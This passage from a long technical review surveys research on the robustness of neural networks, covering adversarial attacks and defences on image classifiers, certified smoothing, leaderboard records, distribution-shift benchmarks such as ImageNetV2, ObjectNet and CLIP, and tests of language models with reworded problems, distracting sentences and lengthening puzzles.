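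The same thing happened in 2024 with a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several noisy copies of the picture at different resolutions, collects predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with a rule that limits the influence of any one layer. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested it on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Against AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, the defended network classified 62% of the pictures correctly. A plain attack with more steps reduced this to 54%. It fell to 33% when they designed the changes on a copy of the network that used a simple average instead of the rule, then applied them to the real network. Averaging over the defence's randomness and adding some other known tricks reduced it to 11%.

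A quick check of the attack would have exposed the problem. Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's last layer so that some small change to each picture was certain to produce a wrong answer, and then ran the original attack. It found such a change only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to show that no such change existed for a defended network.

Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found a bug in an earlier version of this retest that allowed changes up to ten times too large. The corrected attack still defeats the defence, though it was tested on only 100 pictures. Zhang and colleagues write that empirical defences not based on adversarial training "all end up broken without exception", and that breaking a new one no longer takes new ideas, only the careful use of known attacks.

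### Guarantees from added noise

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, so a better attack cannot overturn it. The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee of its type. The system adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, the answer cannot change as long as the total change to the picture is smaller than

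$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, it gives 2.33 and −2.33. With σ = 0.5, R is then 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The guarantee works because the cloud of noisy copies around the original picture overlaps heavily with the cloud around a slightly changed one. The network gives the same answer to any copy that falls in both clouds, so the vote can shift only a little. The proof does not depend on the network's internal workings.

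The radius R limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 covers changing one value from black to white. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a larger photograph, it covers a change of only 0.003 to each, which is less than one brightness step. Raising σ can extend the radius, but the extra noise also makes the picture harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures against changes of length up to 0.5. Each certificate requires many runs of the network and has a small chance of error because the probabilities are estimates. A certificate also shows only that the answer is stable, so a certified answer can still be wrong.

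Other methods prove robustness by calculating limits on what each layer can output. On CIFAR-10, one small network has a proven accuracy of 32.24% against changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. The best known attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proven figure is at most 0.4 percentage points too low. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

### The record so far

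RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, which can change each of a picture's 3,072 values by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly after the attack. The table shows the best leaderboard entry from selected years.

| Year published | Unaltered pictures | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
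| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2018 entry is the network of Madry and colleagues. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the 2024 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It still stood in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, also lists it first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a different network, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28%, but a more suitable attack has since reduced MeanSparse's score to 73.10%.

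Scores for networks trained with conventional adversarial training have held up much better. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) ran 17 attacks in sequence against leading networks, and three of the networks scored only 0.10 to 0.16 points lower than they had under AutoAttack. Networks are harder to defend when they must make finer distinctions. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best robust accuracy recorded by RobustBench is 42.66%.

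Robust networks are also usually less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with undefended ones. On ImageNet, the robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than undefended networks of the same or a closely related design. Only two of the matched robust networks did better than their counterparts, both by less than half a point. However, accuracy on unaltered and on attacked pictures has risen together on the leaderboard since 2018, so the trade-off does not appear to be fixed. More training data, better designs and larger networks can evidently improve both.

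### What more scale would buy

The record network trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures, although CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 for training. To find out how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures. They fitted the results with a formula of the form

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

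where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E remains. With perfect synthetic pictures, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The record network needed a little over 10^21, about a billionth as many. The formula correctly predicted the loss on two sets of synthetic pictures left out of the fit, and the researchers used it to choose the settings for the record network. But an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is uncertain, and all these networks belong to one family of designs. A better training method, which the researchers say the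 field needs, could change the forecast.

Across a wider range of models, increasing model size improves robustness more than adding training data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks used random noise, masks, altered objects and other changes that do not require access to the weights. Ten times as much data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and ten times as many weights reduced it by 13.4%. The direction of this result agrees with Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, under which a model needs many weights to fit its training data smoothly. Some models trained on carefully selected images were more robust than others trained on far more images.

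These results support Marcus's prediction that more data and larger models alone would not solve the problem, at least for image classifiers under this kind of attack. However, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to almost 74%, which shows that the problem can be reduced.

### Whether people are fooled too

A score of 100% may be the wrong target, because people also misclassify some of the altered pictures. Three members of Bartoldson's team tried to classify the 2,629 that the record network had got wrong, and on average they got about 64% right. If people would correctly classify all of the other 7,371, as the network did, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the level at which the formula predicts that networks will stop improving. In some cases, the attack had turned the picture into a clear image of something else. One horse, for example, now looked like another animal.

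Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer fitted their original labels. Leaving these out raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid pictures partly explain why nobody scores 100% but not why people do better than networks.

The human figure is a rough estimate from three researchers who knew the subject and who also misread some of the unaltered pictures, which are only 32 pixels square. More importantly, the attack was designed to fool the network. Nobody can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect a person's judgement, so nobody knows how well people would do against changes designed to fool them.

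Attacks designed for neural networks also have some effect on people. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that pictures altered to fool standard networks misled people who saw them only briefly. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) let people look for as long as they liked and asked which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. Guy Gaziv and colleagues (2023) produced much stronger effects by attacking networks that had already gone through adversarial training, which suggests that such training makes networks rely on features closer to the ones people use.

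Human vision therefore has some of the same weakness, but is much less vulnerable. An undefended CIFAR-10 network gets every picture wrong under an attack that leaves most of them easy for people to recognise.

### How much these attacks resemble real threats

Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that few real attackers need to keep their changes too small to see. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down. A person who sends banned pictures past a filter can crop, rotate or redraw them, because the filter's operator never sees an original to compare them with. A limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value is easy to state and test, but hardly any attackers face such a constraint. The limit does not match human vision either, since moving a picture sideways by one pixel can change many values by more than 8/255 while people barely notice.

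The maintainers of RobustBench reply that robustness to small changes has other benefits, such as making networks easier to interpret and more resistant to other kinds of change. Small changes are also a strict test. A classifier that fails when every input value moves by an imperceptible amount is not using the same evidence as a person, even if nobody would attack it that way. A defence that fails against small changes is unlikely to stop an attacker who can make other changes too.

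How much these failures matter depends on who supplies the inputs. A network that sorts a photographer's own pictures may never be attacked deliberately, and random noise will almost never produce the kind of change an attacker would make. With a spam filter or a face-recognition lock, some people will try many inputs until one works. People also do this to the safeguards on language models, and determined users can still defeat them.

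Most users meet changes that nobody designed, such as fog or an unfamiliar angle, which a certificate for small changes does not cover.

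## Experiments with data from new sources

To measure the effect of changes in data that nobody designed, researchers test a model on held-out examples from the source of its training data and on examples from a different source. The gap between the two scores shows how much performance depends on the source. Researchers have to measure this gap because the theoretical bound on error under a new source is too loose to predict it. The gap can arise because the new examples are harder for people as well as models, or because the model learned patterns that hold only in the original source.

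### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to change the source as little as possible when they rebuilt the ImageNet test set. They repeated the original procedure, collecting photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied much of ImageNet. Paid crowd workers picked out the pictures that showed each category, and the researchers removed wrong labels by hand. On the resulting 10,000 pictures, accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

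Chance cannot explain drops this large on 10,000 pictures. Another suspect was overuse of the old test set, since researchers had spent years adjusting their networks to score well on the same pictures. In that case, the newest networks should have gained little on fresh pictures. Instead, the scores followed a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

Networks that scored one point higher on the old test scored about 1.1 points higher on the new one, and their ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues admit that these results don't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every network's score on the new test by the same amount.

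They think it more likely that the new pictures are slightly harder. For each picture, they recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who said it showed the category. They then drew three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
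| At least 70% of workers agreed | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of the cleaning process therefore changed the scores by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the later convolutional networks in the study.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in how Recht's team matched the new pictures to the originals. Recht's team estimated some selection frequencies from only ten workers. A picture that half of all workers would choose gets at least seven votes out of ten about 17% of the time, so pictures that seem to match the originals can be less clear. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remain unexplained.

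So most of the drop probably came from harder pictures, but they were harder mainly for networks. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people did about equally well on both test sets.

### Blurred pictures, odd angles and new hospitals

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It consists of ImageNet test pictures with added noise, blur, simulated snow and similar damage. They found that ResNet, a later and more accurate design than AlexNet, had hardly improved on it in relative robustness to such damage.

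ObjectNet consists of new photographs that crowd workers took of everyday objects in odd positions, from unusual viewpoints and against random backgrounds. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested two kinds of network on ObjectNet and on the images with the strongest level of damage in ImageNet-C. The two were ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, and BiT, a larger network trained first on 300 million other pictures.

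| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |

Blur destroys information, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. But BiT still recognised about half of the pictures with motion blur, so at least that many kept enough information to be recognised. At least 41 points of ResNet-50's loss therefore came from the network and its training, not from missing information.

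Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the original ObjectNet evaluation had shown networks whole scenes containing several objects. When he isolated the labelled object, he recovered around 10–15% of the reported performance loss. He still agreed that networks do drastically worse on ObjectNet.

In *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues collected distribution shifts that arise in real applications. In one task, models train on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and then classify images from 2016 to 2018. In another, they identify animals photographed by automatic cameras in places absent from the training data. In a third, Camelyon17, they detect tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital, which may stain and scan its slides differently.

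Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many models on Camelyon17. Among those that scored 95% on the hospitals used in training, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Harder slides cannot explain the low scores, because some models were just as accurate at the new hospital. The others had failed to generalise, and testing them on the training hospitals had not revealed this.

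### Texture in place of shape

A network can fail on data from a new source because it relies on a shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks rely on texture. They made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and compared networks' answers with people's. The whole study used 97 human observers and about 49,000 trials. People mostly went by shape, whereas networks trained on ImageNet tended to go by texture.

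In ordinary photographs, elephant skin nearly always belongs to an elephant, so a network can score well without learning an elephant's outline. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue. Networks trained on these pictures relied more on shape and classified damaged images more accurately. The networks were therefore capable of learning shape, but the original photographs had encouraged them to rely on texture.

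Some shortcuts are harder to remove because they improve the score on the old source. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information not in the picture. A classifier that ignored them would do worse on the old test, but it would be more useful to a doctor who has not yet made a diagnosis.

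In other cases, the shortcut and the intended rule score equally well on the old source, as in Marcus's experiment with even numbers.

### Identical training, different networks

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently on other data. To look for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with the same data and settings. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, including the starting weights.

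The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On pixelated pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so copies two standard deviations below and above the average would score about 15% and 24%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not help predict which copies would do better on the damaged ones.

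ObjectNet accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but any two copies gave different answers to 51% of the pictures on average, compared with about 25% of the ImageNet pictures in the same categories. Training on far more data did not remove the problem. Among 30 copies of BiT, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary pictures and 1.9 on those with changed contrast.

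Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease also varied more in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera type supplied only 287 pictures, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the greater variation.

Differences in the random seed account for only a small part of the losses in these experiments. Every copy of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated pictures, and the average loss of 56 points is much larger than the differences between copies. Underspecification matters more for testing than for explaining these losses. If two runs of the same procedure can produce networks with different weaknesses, a good result for one network does not show that the other will do well, even when their ordinary scores match, so engineers have to check each trained network under the conditions it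 will meet.

### Why scores on old and new data rise together

Miller and colleagues found that the straight-line relationship Recht reported is common. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on data from the old source against its accuracy on data from a new one. Both axes used a bell-curve scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. A straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and for 98.4% of the variation on satellite images from later years.

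Changing a network's size, its training time or the number of training examples from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. Older methods, such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression, also fell on this line. The drop in accuracy on a new source is therefore not specific to deep learning, at least for these shifts.

Recht and colleagues show how such a line could arise if the new pictures were simply harder. Suppose each model has a skill s, and each picture has a difficulty that varies along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty in a suitable way, then

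$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. If the new pictures have a higher average difficulty but the same spread, every model moves down the bell-curve scale by the same distance. A distance of 0.34, chosen to fit the data, works well for three very different systems:

| System | Old test | New test, calculated | New test, measured |
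|---|---|---|---|
| Best network of 2018 | 82.9% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 23.5% | 24.1% |

Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation. But it suggests that the drop may be due more to harder test data than to a hidden defect in particular networks.

The regularity is good news for anyone who chooses models by their benchmark scores, because the better model on the old source is usually also better on the new one. It also means that researchers cannot credit a method with extra robustness just because accuracy on the new source went up. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as the distance above the line:

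$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\right)$$

Here, β is the line's prediction of a model's accuracy on the new source, given its accuracy on the old one. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, even if it is very accurate.

One study measured effective robustness in 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that their designers had tried to make robust. Most of the techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, which use unaltered photographs. Resistance to artificial image damage seldom carried over to natural shifts. Networks with adversarial training resisted small changes between neighbouring video frames, but on average their lower overall accuracy outweighed the gain.

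Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On the rebuilt ImageNet and similar test sets, the best models trained on extra data scored only about 1 to 2 percentage points higher than their accuracy on the standard test set would predict. One network trained on 300 million pictures did no better than predicted.

### How CLIP rose above the line

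A much larger gain came with OpenAI's CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the web. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for the text, and training makes the lists similar when a picture and a text belong together. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has not trained on labelled examples for the task.

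Zero-shot CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet. Recht's line predicts an accuracy on the rebuilt test set of

$$1.11 \times 76.2 - 20.2 = 64.4$$

CLIP actually scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness was about 5.7 points. The table compares CLIP with a version whose final step was refitted to ImageNet's labelled pictures, and with EfficientNet-L2, one of the strongest ImageNet networks of the time.

| Test pictures | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP adapted to ImageNet | EfficientNet-L2 |
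|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% | 88.3% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 70.1% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
| ObjectNet | 72.3% | 66.2% | 68.5% |
| Sketches | 60.2% | 57.4% | 47.6% |
| Art and other renditions | 88.9% | 84.2% | 74.7% |

Adapting CLIP raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Its effective robustness on the rebuilt test set shrank to about 1.3 points. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise finds that training CLIP models further on ImageNet makes them less robust, though they remain clearly more robust than ordinary networks.

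This suggests caution about the measure. A network trained on ImageNet has an advantage on that test that zero-shot CLIP doesn't have on any of these tests. Part of CLIP's height above the line may therefore reflect a lower score on ImageNet rather than better performance elsewhere. The lower score can't fully explain the gap, because CLIP beat EfficientNet-L2 on ObjectNet, sketches and renditions despite scoring 12 points less on ImageNet. About 2 points of CLIP's ObjectNet score came from using that test's own category names.

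Radford and colleagues also checked whether CLIP's training data included any of the test images. Across 35 datasets, the typical overlap was about 2%, and it rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

### What made CLIP more robust

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so it was unclear which one explained its success. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

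Earlier experiments had shown that removing training pictures at random lowers a model's accuracy but does not move it off the line, so the researchers could set aside the number of pictures as an explanation. To test the effect of language, they found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures and this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. Both models followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text network improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

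The next experiment kept varied pictures but removed most of the language. A network learned first from nearly 15 million Flickr pictures without their captions, and then from category labels that a program assigned by searching the captions for category names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

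The remaining possible explanations for CLIP's robustness were the phrases used at test time and the training method, which pulls matching pairs together. More than a hundred experiments with different phrases produced no real gain, and neither did several related training methods applied to ImageNet alone. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the source of its training pictures, and they credit the variety of those pictures. Language helps indirectly, because captions let engineers use a huge range of web pictures without paying anyone to label them.

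The experiments support the first part of this conclusion better than the second. They show that changing the source of the pictures changes robustness, but they do not isolate variety from other differences between Flickr and ImageNet.

### Better generalisation or wider training data

CLIP's gains could come from generalising better to unfamiliar pictures or from having trained on more kinds of picture. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested these explanations by removing one kind of picture from the training data, much as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones. The researchers trained one version of CLIP on photographs only, leaving out drawings, paintings and other renditions, and another on equally large random samples of web pictures, of which an estimated 8–14% were renditions. The version trained without renditions did much worse on them at every scale tested.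 CLIP's success with drawings had therefore come largely from training on drawings.

Radford and colleagues had reached a similar view from a simpler test, on the handwritten digits in MNIST. CLIP classified only 88% of them correctly, while logistic regression trained on the raw pixels gets 92.5%. The researchers searched CLIP's training data and found almost no similar images. They write that CLIP "tries to circumvent the problem" of brittle generalisation by training on data so varied that nothing will be unfamiliar, an assumption they call naive. On tasks that its training data probably did not include, such as judging the distance to the nearest car, its answers could be close to random.

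*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also finds that, among the kinds of change it tested, CLIP's robustness advantage over standard models is mostly limited to natural shifts.

For many users, it is enough that the training data include the kinds of picture they supply, even if the model could not have handled those pictures otherwise. ImageNet networks looked much more fragile than CLIP on sketches and odd viewpoints, so some early criticism of deep learning was really criticism of a narrow dataset. But the results support Marcus's thesis that performance depends on how well the training data cover the new inputs. In practice, few users can search 400 million pictures to check whether theirs are covered.

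### Where the line breaks

The line does not hold for Camelyon17 or for small pictures with added random noise, and it fits wildlife photographs much more loosely than satellite images. Miller and colleagues found that strongly altering the training pictures reduced the spread on Camelyon17 but did not eliminate it.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which models that did better on the old source did worse on the new one. This can happen if relying more on a shortcut raises the score on the old source and lowers it on the new one. Researchers usually keep the model with the best score on the old source, so they may discard the most robust models before testing them on the new one. Teney and colleagues suggest that this habit has hidden the pattern from earlier studies. *Data Curation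 Matters* (2025) warns that when tables of data are converted into text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text), predictions of performance on a new source can be spurious if nobody has curated the embeddings.

Newer vision models still have gaps of this kind. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia and MaungMaung (2026) tested CLIP, two later models that link pictures with text (BLIP2 and SigLIP2), and versions of CLIP that other researchers had made robust to adversarial changes. The test pictures included some with misleading written words, and ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. The versions of CLIP meant to be robust were sometimes more vulnerable to these natural difficulties than the originals, so protecting a model against one kind of change can make it more vulnerable to another. The models tested are much smaller than the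 leading multimodal systems of 2026, so the results may not carry over to those systems.

The largest systems are harder to test because web-scale training data already contain blurred photographs, sketches and odd viewpoints. A good score on an old benchmark therefore no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar images, though a poor score still reveals a weakness. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a benchmark designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data. It also reports laboratory tests of students, so models can be compared with people.

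*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that answer questions about pictures, warns that a model that performs well on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts and screenshots. It adds that current benchmarks rarely vary the wording of a question, so it is hard to tell whether a model would give the same answer to a paraphrase.

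## Experiments that reword or repeat a language model's task

A tester can reword a question, change its names and numbers or add an irrelevant sentence, and still know the right answer. If a language model's score then falls, its earlier success depended partly on the form of the question. The tester can also give the model the same task several times, which shows whether a user who has seen one success can expect another.

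### The two language tests in Marcus's case

Marcus's example of reading systems misled by an added sentence comes from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen published systems that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. To each paragraph they added a grammatical sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The right answer was John Elway, but a leading system answered "Jeff Dean" after they added a sentence about a quarterback of that name in an invented "Champ Bowl". The systems' average F1 score, which measures an answer's word overlap with the right one, fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell by about 13 points on the same kind of test.

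Jia and Liang then trained one system on paragraphs with distracting sentences, and its score on such paragraphs rose to about 70%. When they moved the distracting sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and changed the false answers, the score fell to about 39%. The system had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes later tests with more varied distractors, meant to stop systems from learning such superficial clues.

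Much larger language models had a similar weakness. Freda Shi and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems. OpenAI's models of the time had solved some of the original problems with ordinary prompts, but they solved no more than 18% of those consistently across every kind of irrelevant sentence. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped.

Marcus's other test was whether networks could combine familiar words in new ways. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2017) invented a small language of 20,910 commands, called SCAN, in which "jump twice and walk" translates to JUMP JUMP WALK. Networks trained on a random 80% of the commands translated more than 99% of the rest correctly. The researchers then trained networks on a full range of commands with other verbs, but only on "jump" by itself. The best network correctly translated about 1% of new commands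 that combined "jump" with other words. When the researchers repeated the experiment with "turn left", accuracy was about 90%, because the action of turning left also occurred in other training commands, such as "walk left". Elman's network had likewise handled "boy" in a new position because the word was otherwise used like familiar ones.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a standard network design on a stream of small tasks in which word meanings changed from task to task. Each task came with a few examples of correct translations. The network could not rely on memorised meanings, so it had to work them out from the examples and combine them. Its error rate on the "jump" test was at most 0.22%, but it got every answer wrong on commands that needed longer outputs than any in training. The result refutes the claim that networks cannot combine words systematically. It also resembles the convolutional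 solution to Marcus's puzzle with even numbers, because the researchers chose training tasks that varied in the way the test required.

Ready-made language models can also handle the longer commands. Denny Zhou and colleagues (2022) prompted an OpenAI model to split each command into parts and translate them one at a time. With 14 worked examples in the prompt, the model translated at least 99% of the commands correctly, compared with 16% when the prompt showed ordinary step-by-step working. SCAN had been public for years, so the model may have seen some of it in training, but the difference between the two prompts suggests that it did not simply recall the answers.

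### School mathematics with new names and numbers

Models can easily memorise public benchmarks because the questions and answers can end up in their training data. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this with GSM-Symbolic, built from GSM8K, a public set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the 5,000 new versions than on the 100 originals, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

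With only 100 original problems, a model that gets 80% right has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a drop of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. The 5,000 versions are also less informative than 5,000 independent problems would be, because the 50 versions of each problem tend to be easy or hard together. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for this. Only 8 showed a significant change, even before any correction for testing so many models.

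They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh's team had claimed. They measured the size of the numbers in a problem by

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

which adds about 1 for every extra digit. Allowing for γ removed the significant change in half of the remaining cases. Rewording the worked examples in the prompt, or asking for a short program instead of a written answer, also mattered. In five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant under any of four alternative prompts.

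These results weaken the original conclusion, but the other 12 models may still have been affected, since a test based on 100 problems can miss a modest drop. Trouble with large numbers still matters to anyone whose problem contains them, though it is a different fault from reliance on memorised wording. Długosz and colleagues retested open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) from the original list, so their results do not cover the leading systems of 2026.

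They also left out the most striking part of the original study, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the added clause is that five of them were smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and by about 17 for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time. These drops are too large to be due to chance, and they closely resemble what Jia and Liang found in 2017.

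### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

Language models are trained to predict likely text, so Tom McCoy and colleagues (2023) expected them to do better when the task is common and the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if neither should matter.

One of their tests used a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Decoding follows the same rule whatever the message, but GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences and only 13% of those that were unlikely strings of words. It also did better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts that are no harder to compute. An ordinary test would miss much of this, because people who write test questions naturally use common tasks and sensible sentences.

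In 2024, the same team tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. o1 was far more accurate than GPT-4, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Its training for reasoning had reduced the effect of a message's likelihood on accuracy but had not removed it.

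### Puzzles that grow longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) made four puzzles harder by increasing their size while keeping the rules the same. They analysed 25 answers at each size from models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Ordinary language models matched or beat their reasoning versions on small puzzles. The reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and both scored almost zero on large ones.

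In one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Answers to the other puzzles grow more slowly. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives (n + 1)² − 1 moves for swapping two rows of n checkers, and a length proportional to n for rearranging blocks. It argues that the growth in length, the number of available actions and how local each move's effects are all limit what such models can learn.

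A sudden collapse in the Tower of Hanoi does not require a sudden change in the model. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.73% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, and one wrong move ruins the answer:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
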